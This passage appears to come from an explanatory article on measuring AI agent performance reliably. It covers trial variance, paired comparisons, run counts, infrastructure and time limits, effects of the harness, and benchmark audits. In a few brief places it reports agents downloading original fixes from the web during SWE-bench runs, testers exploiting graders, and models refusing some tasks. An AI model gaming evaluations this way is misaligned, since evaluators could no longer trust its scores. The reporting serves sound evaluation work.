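For the airline's agent it is 0.09 / 0.24, or 0.375. The other 62.5% of the variation is luck in the trials, which repeated trials can reduce. Repeats will therefore help a lot when the value is low, but the team would do better to add tasks when it is high.

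Mustahsan and colleagues ran 64 trials per question on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. On its hardest level, the intraclass correlation was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, so about 70% of the variation in GPT-4o's results came from chance differences between trials of the same question. The estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 trials per question on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

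They also treat the intraclass correlation as a sign of the agent's reliability, and advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too. This is harder to justify, because the correlation depends on the tasks as well as the agent. An agent that passes each task 95% of the time has an intraclass correlation of 0, since its success rate is the same on all of them, yet it is clearly more reliable than the airline's agent. In their tests on FRAMES, a set of research questions, the correlation fell from 0.735 for GPT-4o to 0.496 for GPT-5, both with web search, while accuracy rose from 64% to 77%. GPT-5's results varied somewhat more from trial to trial, but their figures imply that most of the drop came from smaller differences in success rate between questions, which are to be expected when an agent gets most of them right.

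Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation between runs, because it changes the agent that the evaluator is testing. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview's average in one harness fell from 31.4% at its usual temperature to 20.4% at temperature 0, though another model, Devstral-2, hardly changed. Lowering the temperature also may not make the score more precise. If a model that used to answer a question correctly 60% of the time now always gives the same answer, it will always be right or always be wrong on that question. The score then depends more on which questions the evaluator chose, and repeating the trials cannot reduce that variation.

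In *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) compared two ways for an agent to search the web. Setting the temperature to 0 for the model that wrote the final answers reduced disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of the comparison stayed almost the same, at 2.38 points compared with 2.36.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose the airline considers a cheaper agent whose success rate is 10 points lower on every task, at 80% on the easy half and 20% on the hard half. If the team ran one trial per task and combined the standard errors of the two agents' scores as if the scores were unrelated, the difference would have a standard error of 7.0 points.

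But both agents attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap. Miller recommends a paired comparison, in which the team subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task and calculates the standard error from the 100 differences. In this example the differences in difficulty cancel out completely, and the standard error falls to 5.6 points. Repeats then help even more:

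| Trials per task for each agent | Unpaired standard error | Paired standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 4.9 points | 2.5 points |

If the team runs each task five times and pairs the results, the true gap of 10 points is four standard errors, so the team will almost certainly detect it. If the team runs each task once and doesn't pair the results, the gap is less than one and a half standard errors, and the team will usually miss it.

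Real agents struggle with only some of the same tasks. If their results vary equally from task to task and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Pairing needs no extra trials, but it requires each agent's result on every task, which many published scores don't include.

The standard error needs a further correction when tasks are related. Miller's examples are reading tests that ask several questions about the same passage. Someone who misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages. Miller found that correcting for this tripled the standard error on one such test.

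Tasks in agent suites often come in related groups. The tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 projects, and a model that knows Django well will have an advantage on all the Django tasks. In a private suite, four tasks might be slight variations on one customer complaint. If a suite has 10 such groups of four, and the tasks in each group always pass or fail together, its 40 tasks are only as informative as 10, and the standard error is twice what it would be if all 40 were independent. A clustered standard error corrects for this by allowing results within a group to be related, but it is less reliable when there are few groups, as with SWE-bench's 12 projects.

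### How many runs can detect a given difference?

Before paying for a comparison, an evaluator can work out whether it is likely to detect a difference that matters. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of announcing one between equally good agents. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs per agent, *n*, from the real difference, Δ, and the standard deviation between runs, σ:

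*n* = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their experiments, the formula gives:

| Real difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

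Each run covers all 500 tasks, so 36 runs are 18,000 trials for each agent. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs. Like the right-hand column of the earlier table, this table covers only differences on these particular tasks. To show that one agent is better at fixing bugs in general, an evaluator may also need more tasks. By Miller's method, detecting a three-point difference in general ability can take more than 700 independent questions, even if results don't vary from run to run.

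The same formula works for a private suite, where scores vary more between runs because there are fewer tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 5.3 points on 40 tasks. If the airline's 40 tasks are about as unpredictable as those in SWE-bench Verified, the team needs about 18 trials per task for each agent to detect a five-point difference, and five to detect a ten-point difference. With one trial per task, it can detect a difference of about 21 points. A suite of this size is therefore suited to detecting the large changes of early development, as Anthropic advises.

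Published comparisons often fall well short of these numbers. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 171 results from nine papers on methods that automatically improve an agent by rewriting its instructions, notes or software and keeping the versions that score highest. The new method typically beat its strongest rival by 3.4 points, and none of the results included an estimate of the variation between runs.

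They then ran seven such methods themselves, with models that included GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. When they evaluated the same agent repeatedly on Terminal-Bench, its scores had a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. The difference is probably in large part because they tested on far fewer tasks than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a 3.4-point difference between two methods would take about 23 runs of each, and detecting a 1.2-point difference would take 181. Comparing two finished agents would take fewer runs, because a method also produces a different agent each time someone uses it. With only one run per method, the best of four methods would score highest 33% of the time, compared with 25% if the ranking were random.

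The methods had the same problem when they chose which versions to keep. On a set of tasks from Terminal-Bench, Zeng and colleagues found that comparing two versions by their scores in one trial per task identified the better one 49.7% of the time. A team that tunes an agent by hand can make the same mistake. If it tries 20 equally good sets of instructions on a suite where scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest-scoring set will be about 2.8 points above the average by luck alone. The team should run the winner and the old version again and use only the new trials to decide between them.

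A single task can also be too noisy to rank agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent harness and model 52 times each on their flight-delay task. Results varied more between identical runs of a typical pairing than between the six pairings' averages. Three attempts were enough to get a better program, but when they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that detecting the differences between harnesses would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

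### More tasks or more trials?

Many teams can't afford nine runs of a large benchmark, particularly when a single attempt can use tens of millions of tokens, as in SWE-Marathon. They can still use the calculations to get the most from a fixed number of trials.

If a team can afford *B* trials in total, spread over *N* tasks, the variance of its score is:

Var(*pᵢ*) / *N* + mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / *B*

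The part of the error that comes from luck in the trials depends only on the total number of trials. The other part shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that a team should use every task it has before repeating any. For the airline's agent, 500 trials give a standard error of 3.5 points if the team runs 100 tasks five times each, and 2.2 points if it runs 500 similar tasks once each.

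Ning and colleagues tested the rule with a real budget of about 34 million tokens. They compared the same two search strategies in three ways:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

Using more questions gave the most precise comparison. This result comes from only one pair of strategies and one family of models, but it agrees with the formula. It was less clear which plan cost the least money, because more questions also meant more searches, which a provider may charge for separately.

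The rule assumes that adding a good task costs only as much as running it. Writing and reviewing a new task can cost far more than another trial, and more trials won't correct the error from a broken task. A team with 50 sound tasks would probably do better to run each five times than to add 200 that nobody has checked. Measuring pass^k also requires at least *k* trials of each task. If a team cares only about results on a fixed suite, extra trials reduce all the uncertainty that matters.

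Those extra trials are most useful on tasks with uncertain results. In the AgentLens test, a sixth run of the 15 cases that always passed would probably have added little, while the 16 that varied accounted for nearly all the instability. A team can run every task a few times and then repeat only the ones that vary, as long as it averages each task's trials before averaging over tasks. Otherwise the unstable tasks would count for more. It should still repeat the stable ones occasionally, because an agent with an 80% success rate on a task will pass all five trials about a third of the time.

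A team can also reasonably start with a small comparison and stop if the gap is very large. It should decide beforehand when it will look at the results and how large a gap would justify stopping. If it checks after every run and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, it will find differences between equally good agents much more than 5% of the time.

Some evaluators save money by running only part of a benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, simulated this with complete records from public benchmarks, revealing two agents' results a few tasks at a time and checking whether the partial results led to the same conclusion as the full results about which agent was better. Huang required an error rate of at most 5%, a fair mix of task types, and a conclusion in at least 75% of comparisons. AppWorld met these conditions with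 15% of its tasks and τ-bench with 25%, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, did not meet them even with 95%.

These percentages apply to the agents in the records, and a team comparing two very different agents could stop sooner. Huang's strictest test also counts a one-task lead as a real win. On SWE-bench Verified, one task is 0.2 percentage points, far less than the difference between two runs of the same agent. Rerunning the full benchmark would therefore probably have reversed some of the comparisons that needed nearly all the tasks. When Huang required a lead of 5 or 10 points to prefer one agent, SWE-bench Lite met the conditions with fewer tasks.

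## How much do the environment and the agent harness change the score?

An agent's score also depends on the machine it runs on, because the agent installs software, runs tests and waits for web pages during the trial. If the machine runs out of memory, the agent may fail for a reason that has little to do with its ability.

### A clean environment for every trial

Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment. The evaluation harness can do this by creating a new container or virtual machine for each trial, loading a fresh copy of the database, and deleting both afterwards. Trials that share a machine can fail together if they fill up the same disk or compete for the same memory.

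When several trials share a fault, the score is much less precise than it would be with the same number of independent trials. Suppose the airline's team runs 100 trials, ten on each of ten servers, and its agent passes 80% of the time on a working server. Each server has a 10% chance of a fault that makes all ten of its trials fail, which lowers the expected score from 80% to 72%. The standard error is 8.5 points, compared with 4.5 if the faults hit single trials at random, so the 100 trials are only as informative as 28 independent ones.

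Containers don't isolate trials completely, because the trials still call the same model provider and may use the same live websites. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks. Using hundreds of virtual machines at once cut the running time from weeks to hours, but the trials could hit providers' request limits, so the measured times may not reflect ordinary use. On the three benchmarks whose transcripts they checked for obstacles such as a crashing browser or a missing file, agents met at least one in roughly 40% of failed tasks, though they would have failed some of those tasks anyway.

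### Memory and processor limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was how Anthropic enforced the benchmark's limits. Terminal-Bench lists the memory and processor capacity for each task. The software that runs containers reserves a *guaranteed allocation* for each one and shuts it down if it exceeds a separate *kill limit*. Anthropic had set both to the listed amount, so the software would shut down a container listed at 4 GB if it briefly needed slightly more. The company that ran containers for the leaderboard let them exceed the listed amount temporarily.

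Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, agent harness and tasks. These are the results at three of them:

| Resources available | Trials with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly the listed amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the listed amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
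| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Giving agents up to three times the listed resources mainly prevented crashes. Success hardly changed, because most of the agents whose containers crashed weren't on their way to a correct solution. Above three times, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but success rose by almost 4. Preventing crashes could explain less than half of this gain, even if every trial saved from a crash had passed. The additional resources also let agents install large packages or run tests that need a lot of memory, so they could solve tasks they couldn't solve before.

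A task called `bn-fit-modify` shows how a memory limit can affect a comparison between models. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the usual Python data science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Both approaches are reasonable, but the memory limit determines which works.

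Anthropic recommends setting the kill limit above the guaranteed allocation and choosing the gap so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a kill limit of three times the listed amount. This standard is weak if the evaluator runs few trials, because even a large effect could then fall within the noise. Even in Anthropic's experiment, the two-point difference below the threefold limit could be real.

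The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each, and agents scored 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. If these tasks are about as unpredictable as those in SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of that difference is about one point, so chance could explain it, although scores did rise with each increase in memory. Anthropic saw scores move in the same direction with several Claude models but didn't rigorously test other companies' models. It advises scepticism about leads of less than three points until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its service responds more slowly when busy, but it hasn't measured this formally. A team comparing two agents can guard against such effects by alternating their trials instead of testing the agents on different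 days.

The software in a container also affects the score. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that the AI developer Z.ai adapted to run Claude Code. Some containers lacked a package of system utilities, which made the agent crash. In another task, the agent's build used so many processor cores at once that it ran out of memory. Z.ai reports that fixing the environments, without changing any instructions, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. But Z.ai also added a note to five tasks telling the agent that it couldn't view images, which would handicap an agent that can. The official repaired version makes no changes for particular harnesses.

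### Time limits

Agents run out of time much more often than they run out of memory. In Buchanan and colleagues' tests of Terminal-Bench 2.1 at the standard time limits, over half of failed trials had timed out. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI, Google's agent harness, to 68% in Claude Code, though these harnesses ran different models. The grader checks whatever the agent left behind, so an agent can still pass after a timeout, and 11.8% of timed-out trials did.

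Some of the agents then got up to 32 times as long. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's simple neutral harness. With the extended limits, this gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was therefore mostly speed, since the same model could solve nearly as many tasks through a plain terminal when it had enough time.

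Smaller models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved more tasks as the time limit rose, but their scores levelled off below those of the stronger models. Most agents rarely timed out at the longest limit, so the tasks they still failed were probably beyond them in that setup.

### Is speed part of ability?

Terminal-Bench's developers at first treated speed as part of the test. *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes an entry from OpenBlock Labs that seemed to qualify for first place. The company had allowed 30 minutes for every task, although most had a five-minute limit. The developers compared this to giving one student extra time in an exam and removed the score. OpenBlock ran its agent again with the correct limits and still came first. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that, under the later rules for Terminal-Bench 2.0, entrants may not change the limits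 on time, processor, memory or storage.

The developers have since made speed much less important. For version 4.0, they used Anthropic's method to choose limits loose enough not to affect the results, and frontier models now rarely reach the eight-hour limit. Terminal-Bench (2026) also introduced Challenges, projects that would take a team of experts months, with no limits on time or resources. Working slowly is still a handicap in practice. In early attempts at the Challenges, agents often ran a full set of tests, which could take over 20 minutes, when a few tests would have been enough.

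Whether speed should count depends on what the score is for. A customer waiting to change a flight will give up if the agent takes ten minutes, so the airline should count such a trial as a failure. If an agent converts old records overnight, it makes no difference whether it finishes at two or at five. A risk assessment needs generous time limits, because someone misusing an agent could let it run for days.

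Clock time also depends on how busy the provider's servers are. A limit on tokens or steps is steadier for comparing models' abilities, though a token or step doesn't represent the same amount of work in every agent. A product team should instead limit clock time and run the tests on the service its customers will use.

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose a single time limit can record when each trial finished and report the success rate at several limits, such as five minutes, 30 minutes and eight hours. If the agent knows its deadline, these rates only approximate how it would score under each limit, because an agent with eight hours may work differently from one with five minutes. Terminal-Bench has told agents their time limit since version 3.0.

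### How much does the harness matter?

Researchers disagree about whether the harness or the model matters more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, changing the harness often makes more difference than switching between frontier models of similar ability. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points. The scores of the six leading models in the standard harness differed by at most 4.9 points. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness designed for editing code, and 34% in a general-purpose harness.

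These examples show that large effects occur, but Zhang and colleagues chose them from published results, so they are a poor guide to the typical effect. Web access could also explain part of some gaps, because a harness with a search tool can help an agent find published fixes.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is a more careful comparison of seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, with many of the combinations repeated without changes. Claude Code and OpenCode have tools for searching and editing files, and they shorten the history when it gets too long. mini-SWE-agent has only a command line and never shortens the history. All trials ran offline because, in early runs with web access, agents had downloaded the original fix in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials.

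On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the best harness depended on the model. Here are the numbers of tasks that four of the models passed in each run:

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

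Changing the harness reversed the verdict on a median of 13% of these tasks, the same as running the same agent again, while changing the model reversed 26%. Forty-five tasks are too few to detect a 13-point difference reliably, so this result alone doesn't prove that the harnesses were equally good. But Liu and Han also ran four of the models on most of the remaining tasks, where Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 points. The data ruled out an average difference of more than about one point.

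Some combinations of model and harness did change the score. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on the length of each response. When the limit cut off a response, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. OpenCode lost 33 trials this way, about 7% of the total. Raising the limit helped in a follow-up test, though not by enough to rule out chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set.

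Other evidence suggests that the model usually matters more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed scores from many benchmarks together to estimate the separate effects of models and harnesses. The best and worst models were about 45 points apart, and the best and worst harnesses about 9. This doesn't directly contradict Zhang and colleagues, because their claim concerns models of similar ability, which would span a much smaller range. Averages can also hide opposing effects. According to *When Agents Fail* (2026), changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark.

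The advantage of an elaborate harness over a simple one may be shrinking as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent beat the simpler mini-SWE-agent by 9.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 4.1 with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger model can solve many tasks with just a command line. Very weak models may also benefit less, because they can't use the extra tools well.

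Together, these studies suggest that switching between two mature harnesses usually changes a strong model's score by a few points at most. The gap can reach tens of points if a harness doesn't suit the work, cuts off the model's responses or is too slow for the time limit. Even a few points can decide first place on a leaderboard, so any comparison still needs to account for the harness.

Zhang and colleagues recommend either running every model in the same harness, or running every model in several harnesses and reporting how the ranking changes. The first design gives a fair ranking for that harness but perhaps not for others. The second is more informative but takes several times as many runs, and a product team with one harness rarely needs it.

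### The same score at a different price

Two agents with nearly the same score can cost very different amounts to run. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to test GPT-5 in one harness and $1,577 to test Claude Sonnet 4 in another, and the scores were two points apart. Since both the model and the harness differed, this comparison doesn't show how much of the ninefold cost difference came from the harness.

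Liu and Han compared harnesses while keeping the model the same. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hardest tasks, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no clear difference in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per trial than the cheapest. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But the lighter harness doesn't always use fewer tokens overall. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three harnesses because it sent its growing history again at every step.

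Specialised harnesses can be worth their higher price. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, a harness built for CORE-Bench beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons, and SWE-agent beat the general-purpose harness in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was usually cheaper. More reasoning was less reliably worth paying for, as a higher reasoning setting gave an equal or lower score in 21 of 36 comparisons.

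Kapoor and colleagues plot agents' accuracy against their cost and mark the *Pareto frontier*, the agents that offer the best accuracy for a given budget. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Prices change quickly, and OpenAI has cut the price of its o3 model by 80% since release, so reporting token counts alongside dollar costs is useful.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800, but a single run of GAIA with a leading model can cost $2,829.

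### What to report with a score

The Terminal-Bench leaderboard for version 2.1 gives a margin of error, the reasoning setting, the date and the cost with each score. One agent scored 83.1% for $2,059 and another 79.3% for $134, so a buyer can judge whether 3.8 points are worth fifteen times the price. A full report of a score would include:

- *Model:* the exact version, reasoning setting, provider and test dates. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model under the same name without notice. Epoch AI adds that some harnesses adjust the amount of reasoning themselves, in ways an evaluator can't control.
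- *Agent harness:* its name, version and any changed settings, along with its instructions and examples if they are public. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one harness's results on τ-bench because its built-in examples included real tasks from the benchmark.
- *Tools:* what the agent could use, and whether it had access to the web.
- *Resources:* the processor, memory and storage for each task, with both the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit.
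- *Time limit:* the limit for each task, any limits on steps or tokens, whether the agent knew about them, and how many trials reached them.
- *Trials:* the number per task, the margin of error, and how the evaluator treated trials that infrastructure faults ruined. If an agent passes 60% of all trials and 5.8% end in such faults, leaving those out raises its score to 63.7%. A sensible rule is to repeat a trial if the fault had nothing to do with the agent, but to count it as a failure if the agent exceeded a published limit. Buchanan and colleagues left out roughly 27% of their trials when they analysed why agents fail, which shows how much this choice can matter.
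- *Suite version:* the version number and any tasks left out. Terminal-Bench now treats a change in the agent's resources as a new version that requires new trials.
- *Cost:* dollars and tokens per trial and per solved task, with the date of the prices.

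## How is a suite kept useful as models improve?

A suite can lose its value within months in either of two ways. Agents may improve until they pass nearly every task, so their scores no longer show which agent is better. The tasks may also stop working properly as the software packages and websites they depend on change.

### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of suite. A *capability suite* contains tasks the agent struggles with, so its pass rate starts low and leaves room for progress. For the airline's agent, it might include rebooking a family of five after a cancelled connection. A *regression suite* checks that the agent can still do tasks it already handled, such as booking the cheapest direct flight, and its pass rate should stay close to 100%.

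Tasks that nearly always pass add little random variation, which makes a regression suite more sensitive to drops in performance. Suppose a team runs each of 100 tasks once before and once after a change. If the success rate on every task falls from 99% to 94%, the drop is about two standard errors, so the team has a fair chance of noticing it. A drop from 50% to 45% is less than one standard error and will usually be hard to distinguish from random variation.

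Once the agent handles a capability task reliably, the team can move the task to the regression suite and run it continuously. One pass isn't enough to justify the move. Twenty straight passes are better evidence, because an agent with a success rate of 86% or lower would pass twenty in a row less than 5% of the time. The team then has to replace the moved tasks with harder ones, or its capability suite will gradually become a second regression suite.

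Anthropic also writes capability tasks that no current model does well. It often builds features that work just well enough today, betting that models will improve within a few months. Running the suite on each new model quickly shows which bets were right.

### Why large gains look small near the ceiling

Models went from 40% to over 80% on SWE-bench Verified in about a year, by Anthropic's account, and then progress slowed. Part of any such slowdown is arithmetic, because an agent that halves its failures gains 30 points if it starts at 40%, 10 points at 80% and only 2 at 96%. The remaining tasks are also the hardest, so halving failures at high scores may take a larger improvement in ability than it did at lower ones.

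Broken tasks make this worse by lowering the highest score an agent can reach. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" and estimates that 5% to 10% of its tasks contain errors. If 8% of a suite's tasks are impossible, an agent that moves from 84% to 88% has halved its avoidable failures, although its score has risen by only four points.

A suite can also miss an improvement because its tasks are too short. Qodo, a startup that makes a code-review tool, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its one-shot coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built a new set of agent tests, which Anthropic says gave a much clearer picture of progress. Anthropic, which sells the model, published no scores from either set, so the size of the gain is unknown.

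### The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench shows how much upkeep even a careful benchmark needs. Before version 2.0 was released, people and language models reviewed its tasks, and testers tried to pass them by exploiting the graders. Within months of the release, it had more than 50 open defect reports.

Such a report doesn't establish what caused the fault or how to fix it. Buchanan and colleagues therefore built a workflow in which AI agents investigate each task and people make the decisions:

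1. *Gathering evidence:* One agent collects the task's files, transcripts of earlier trials and users' reports, without judging them.
2. *Auditing:* A second agent applies a rubric that follows the checklist by Zhu and colleagues. It names the task's main defect, if there is one, and drafts a repair.
3. *Verifying:* A third agent runs the reference solution, challenges the second agent's conclusion and checks whether the repair would fix the underlying fault.
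4. *Approval:* A maintainer of the benchmark accepts or rejects the repair. The agents cannot change the benchmark themselves.

The workflow turned up defects in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%), about half of which users or an earlier audit by Z.ai had already reported. There were three kinds of defect:

- *Mismatch between the instruction and the grader* affected 57% of the 28 tasks. In `query-optimize`, the tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged down to the last byte, but the instruction did not mention this.
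- *Drift* affected 43%. Something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a package version, a public web service or the content of a web page.
- *Environment faults* affected 29%. Many came from limits on memory, processors or time that contributors had based on their own use and set too tightly.

The shares add up to more than 100% because some tasks had several defects. A better review before release might have caught the mismatches and tight limits, but it could not have caught drift, which starts only after release. Drift is also hard to recognise by reading. When cheaper models audited the tasks, they agreed moderately well on which tasks to flag (kappa 0.55 to 0.77) but poorly on whether drift was the cause (0.21 to 0.41). Running the reference solution is more reliable, because every case of drift in the audit had broken it.

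If an instruction and a test conflict, the maintainer can change either one. Z.ai added the tests' hidden requirements to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often loosened the test so that any correct solution would pass, because telling the agent what the grader checks for gives away part of the answer.

### What the repairs did to scores and rankings

The repaired benchmark became Terminal-Bench 2.1. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, and scores rose by as much as 12 points. The pass rates for each repaired task imply an average gain of about four points, most of it from five tasks. Agents passed `polyglot-c-py`, for example, in 5% of trials before the repair and 80% afterwards. Some pass rates fell, including that of `overfull-hbox`, which dropped from 53.3% to 36.7%. Before the repair, a faulty environment had left that task's grader without a correct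 answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong ones.

The ranking of the agents hardly changed. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When no agents are tied, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the number of places each agent moved. For the 19 agents, ρ was 0.958, which corresponds to a typical move of about one and a half places. No agent moved more than three places.

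Some of this stability is unsurprising, because 61 of the 89 tasks were the same in both versions and the agents differed widely in ability. The stability is also little help in choosing between two agents ranked next to each other. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, for instance, rose over seven points more than expected from the overall trend and climbed three places.

### How good are AI auditors?

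Buchanan and colleagues compared the tasks their workflow flagged with the 28 that the maintainers repaired. Of the flagged tasks, 57.1% were among the 28 (*precision*), and the workflow flagged 71.4% of the 28 (*recall*). These figures are consistent with 35 flagged tasks, 20 of which were repaired. Flagging 35 tasks at random would have found about 11 of the repaired tasks.

This test was not independent, because the workflow had helped to produce the list of repairs. Defects that the workflow had originally found and a maintainer had agreed with counted in its favour, while defects that nobody had found did not count against it. Buchanan and colleagues turned off the auditors' web search to stop them looking up existing reports, but the list still depended partly on the workflow's own findings. They describe the figures only as agreement with the release.

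A second trial, on a draft of Harbor-Index, provides better evidence. Harbor-Index is a collection of tasks from other benchmarks. Its developers manually reviewed 34 randomly chosen tasks, whether or not the workflow had flagged them, and confirmed defects in 12 of the 14 it had flagged, a precision of 86%. With so few tasks, the true precision could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. Precision also tends to be higher when defects are common, and the draft had more opportunities for defects than a finished benchmark because its tasks had been converted into a shared format. The workflow missed a wrong reference answer, an inconsistent grader, a question with two plausible answers, and two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks.

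A much simpler audit can also find real defects. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings and asks it to find contradictions. In ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. One instruction told the agent to write chemical structures in a notation called SMILES, but the grader checked for drug names such as "Foscarnet". Human reviewers had missed this mismatch in several rounds of checks.

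Tu and colleagues then tested BenchGuard on 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had separately corrected 24 problems. Five models together identified 20 of them (83.3%), while the best single model identified 13 (54.2%). The audit cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes. But the five models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, which someone had to check for false alarms. Reviewing the findings that didn't match the experts' corrections took less than an hour and uncovered five more likely faults. All five models noticed that one task's reference solution silently dropped two samples, which the experts had not marked.

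The experts' corrections came from Phylo, where several of the researchers work, although Tu and colleagues say the corrections were made independently of BenchGuard. BenchGuard's basic audit only reads files, so it cannot detect changes in outside packages. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an auditor that can run code and inspect containers. Its developers applied it to 168 benchmarks.

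### Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its version numbers

Version 4.0, released in August 2026, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight were saturated, two had publicly available solutions, and models refused to attempt another two. The last two had quality or compatibility problems that the developers could not resolve.

Terminal-Bench defines a task as saturated when models of every size, in every family of the latest generation, solve it five times out of five. If ten models each had a 95% chance of passing a task on each trial, all 50 trials would succeed only about 8% of the time, so the task would probably stay in the benchmark. The rule is therefore more likely to keep a task that provides little new information than to remove one that still separates the models.

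Removing saturated tasks saves money, but it does not make a comparison more precise. Suppose two agents pass 86 and 80 of 100 tasks, including 40 that every agent always passes. Without those 40, they score 77% and 67%, so the gap grows from 6 to 10 points. The difference is still six tasks, and it is just as likely to be due to luck. Only new tasks that the agents sometimes fail can add information.

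Since version 4.0, the three parts of the version number have told evaluators what to do with earlier results:

- *Rerun:* The first number changes if the agent faces something different, such as a new task, a reworded instruction or more memory. Evaluators need new trials.
- *Regrade:* The second changes if only the grader is different, for instance because the developers loosened a test that was too strict. Evaluators can apply the new grader to the work that agents have already done.
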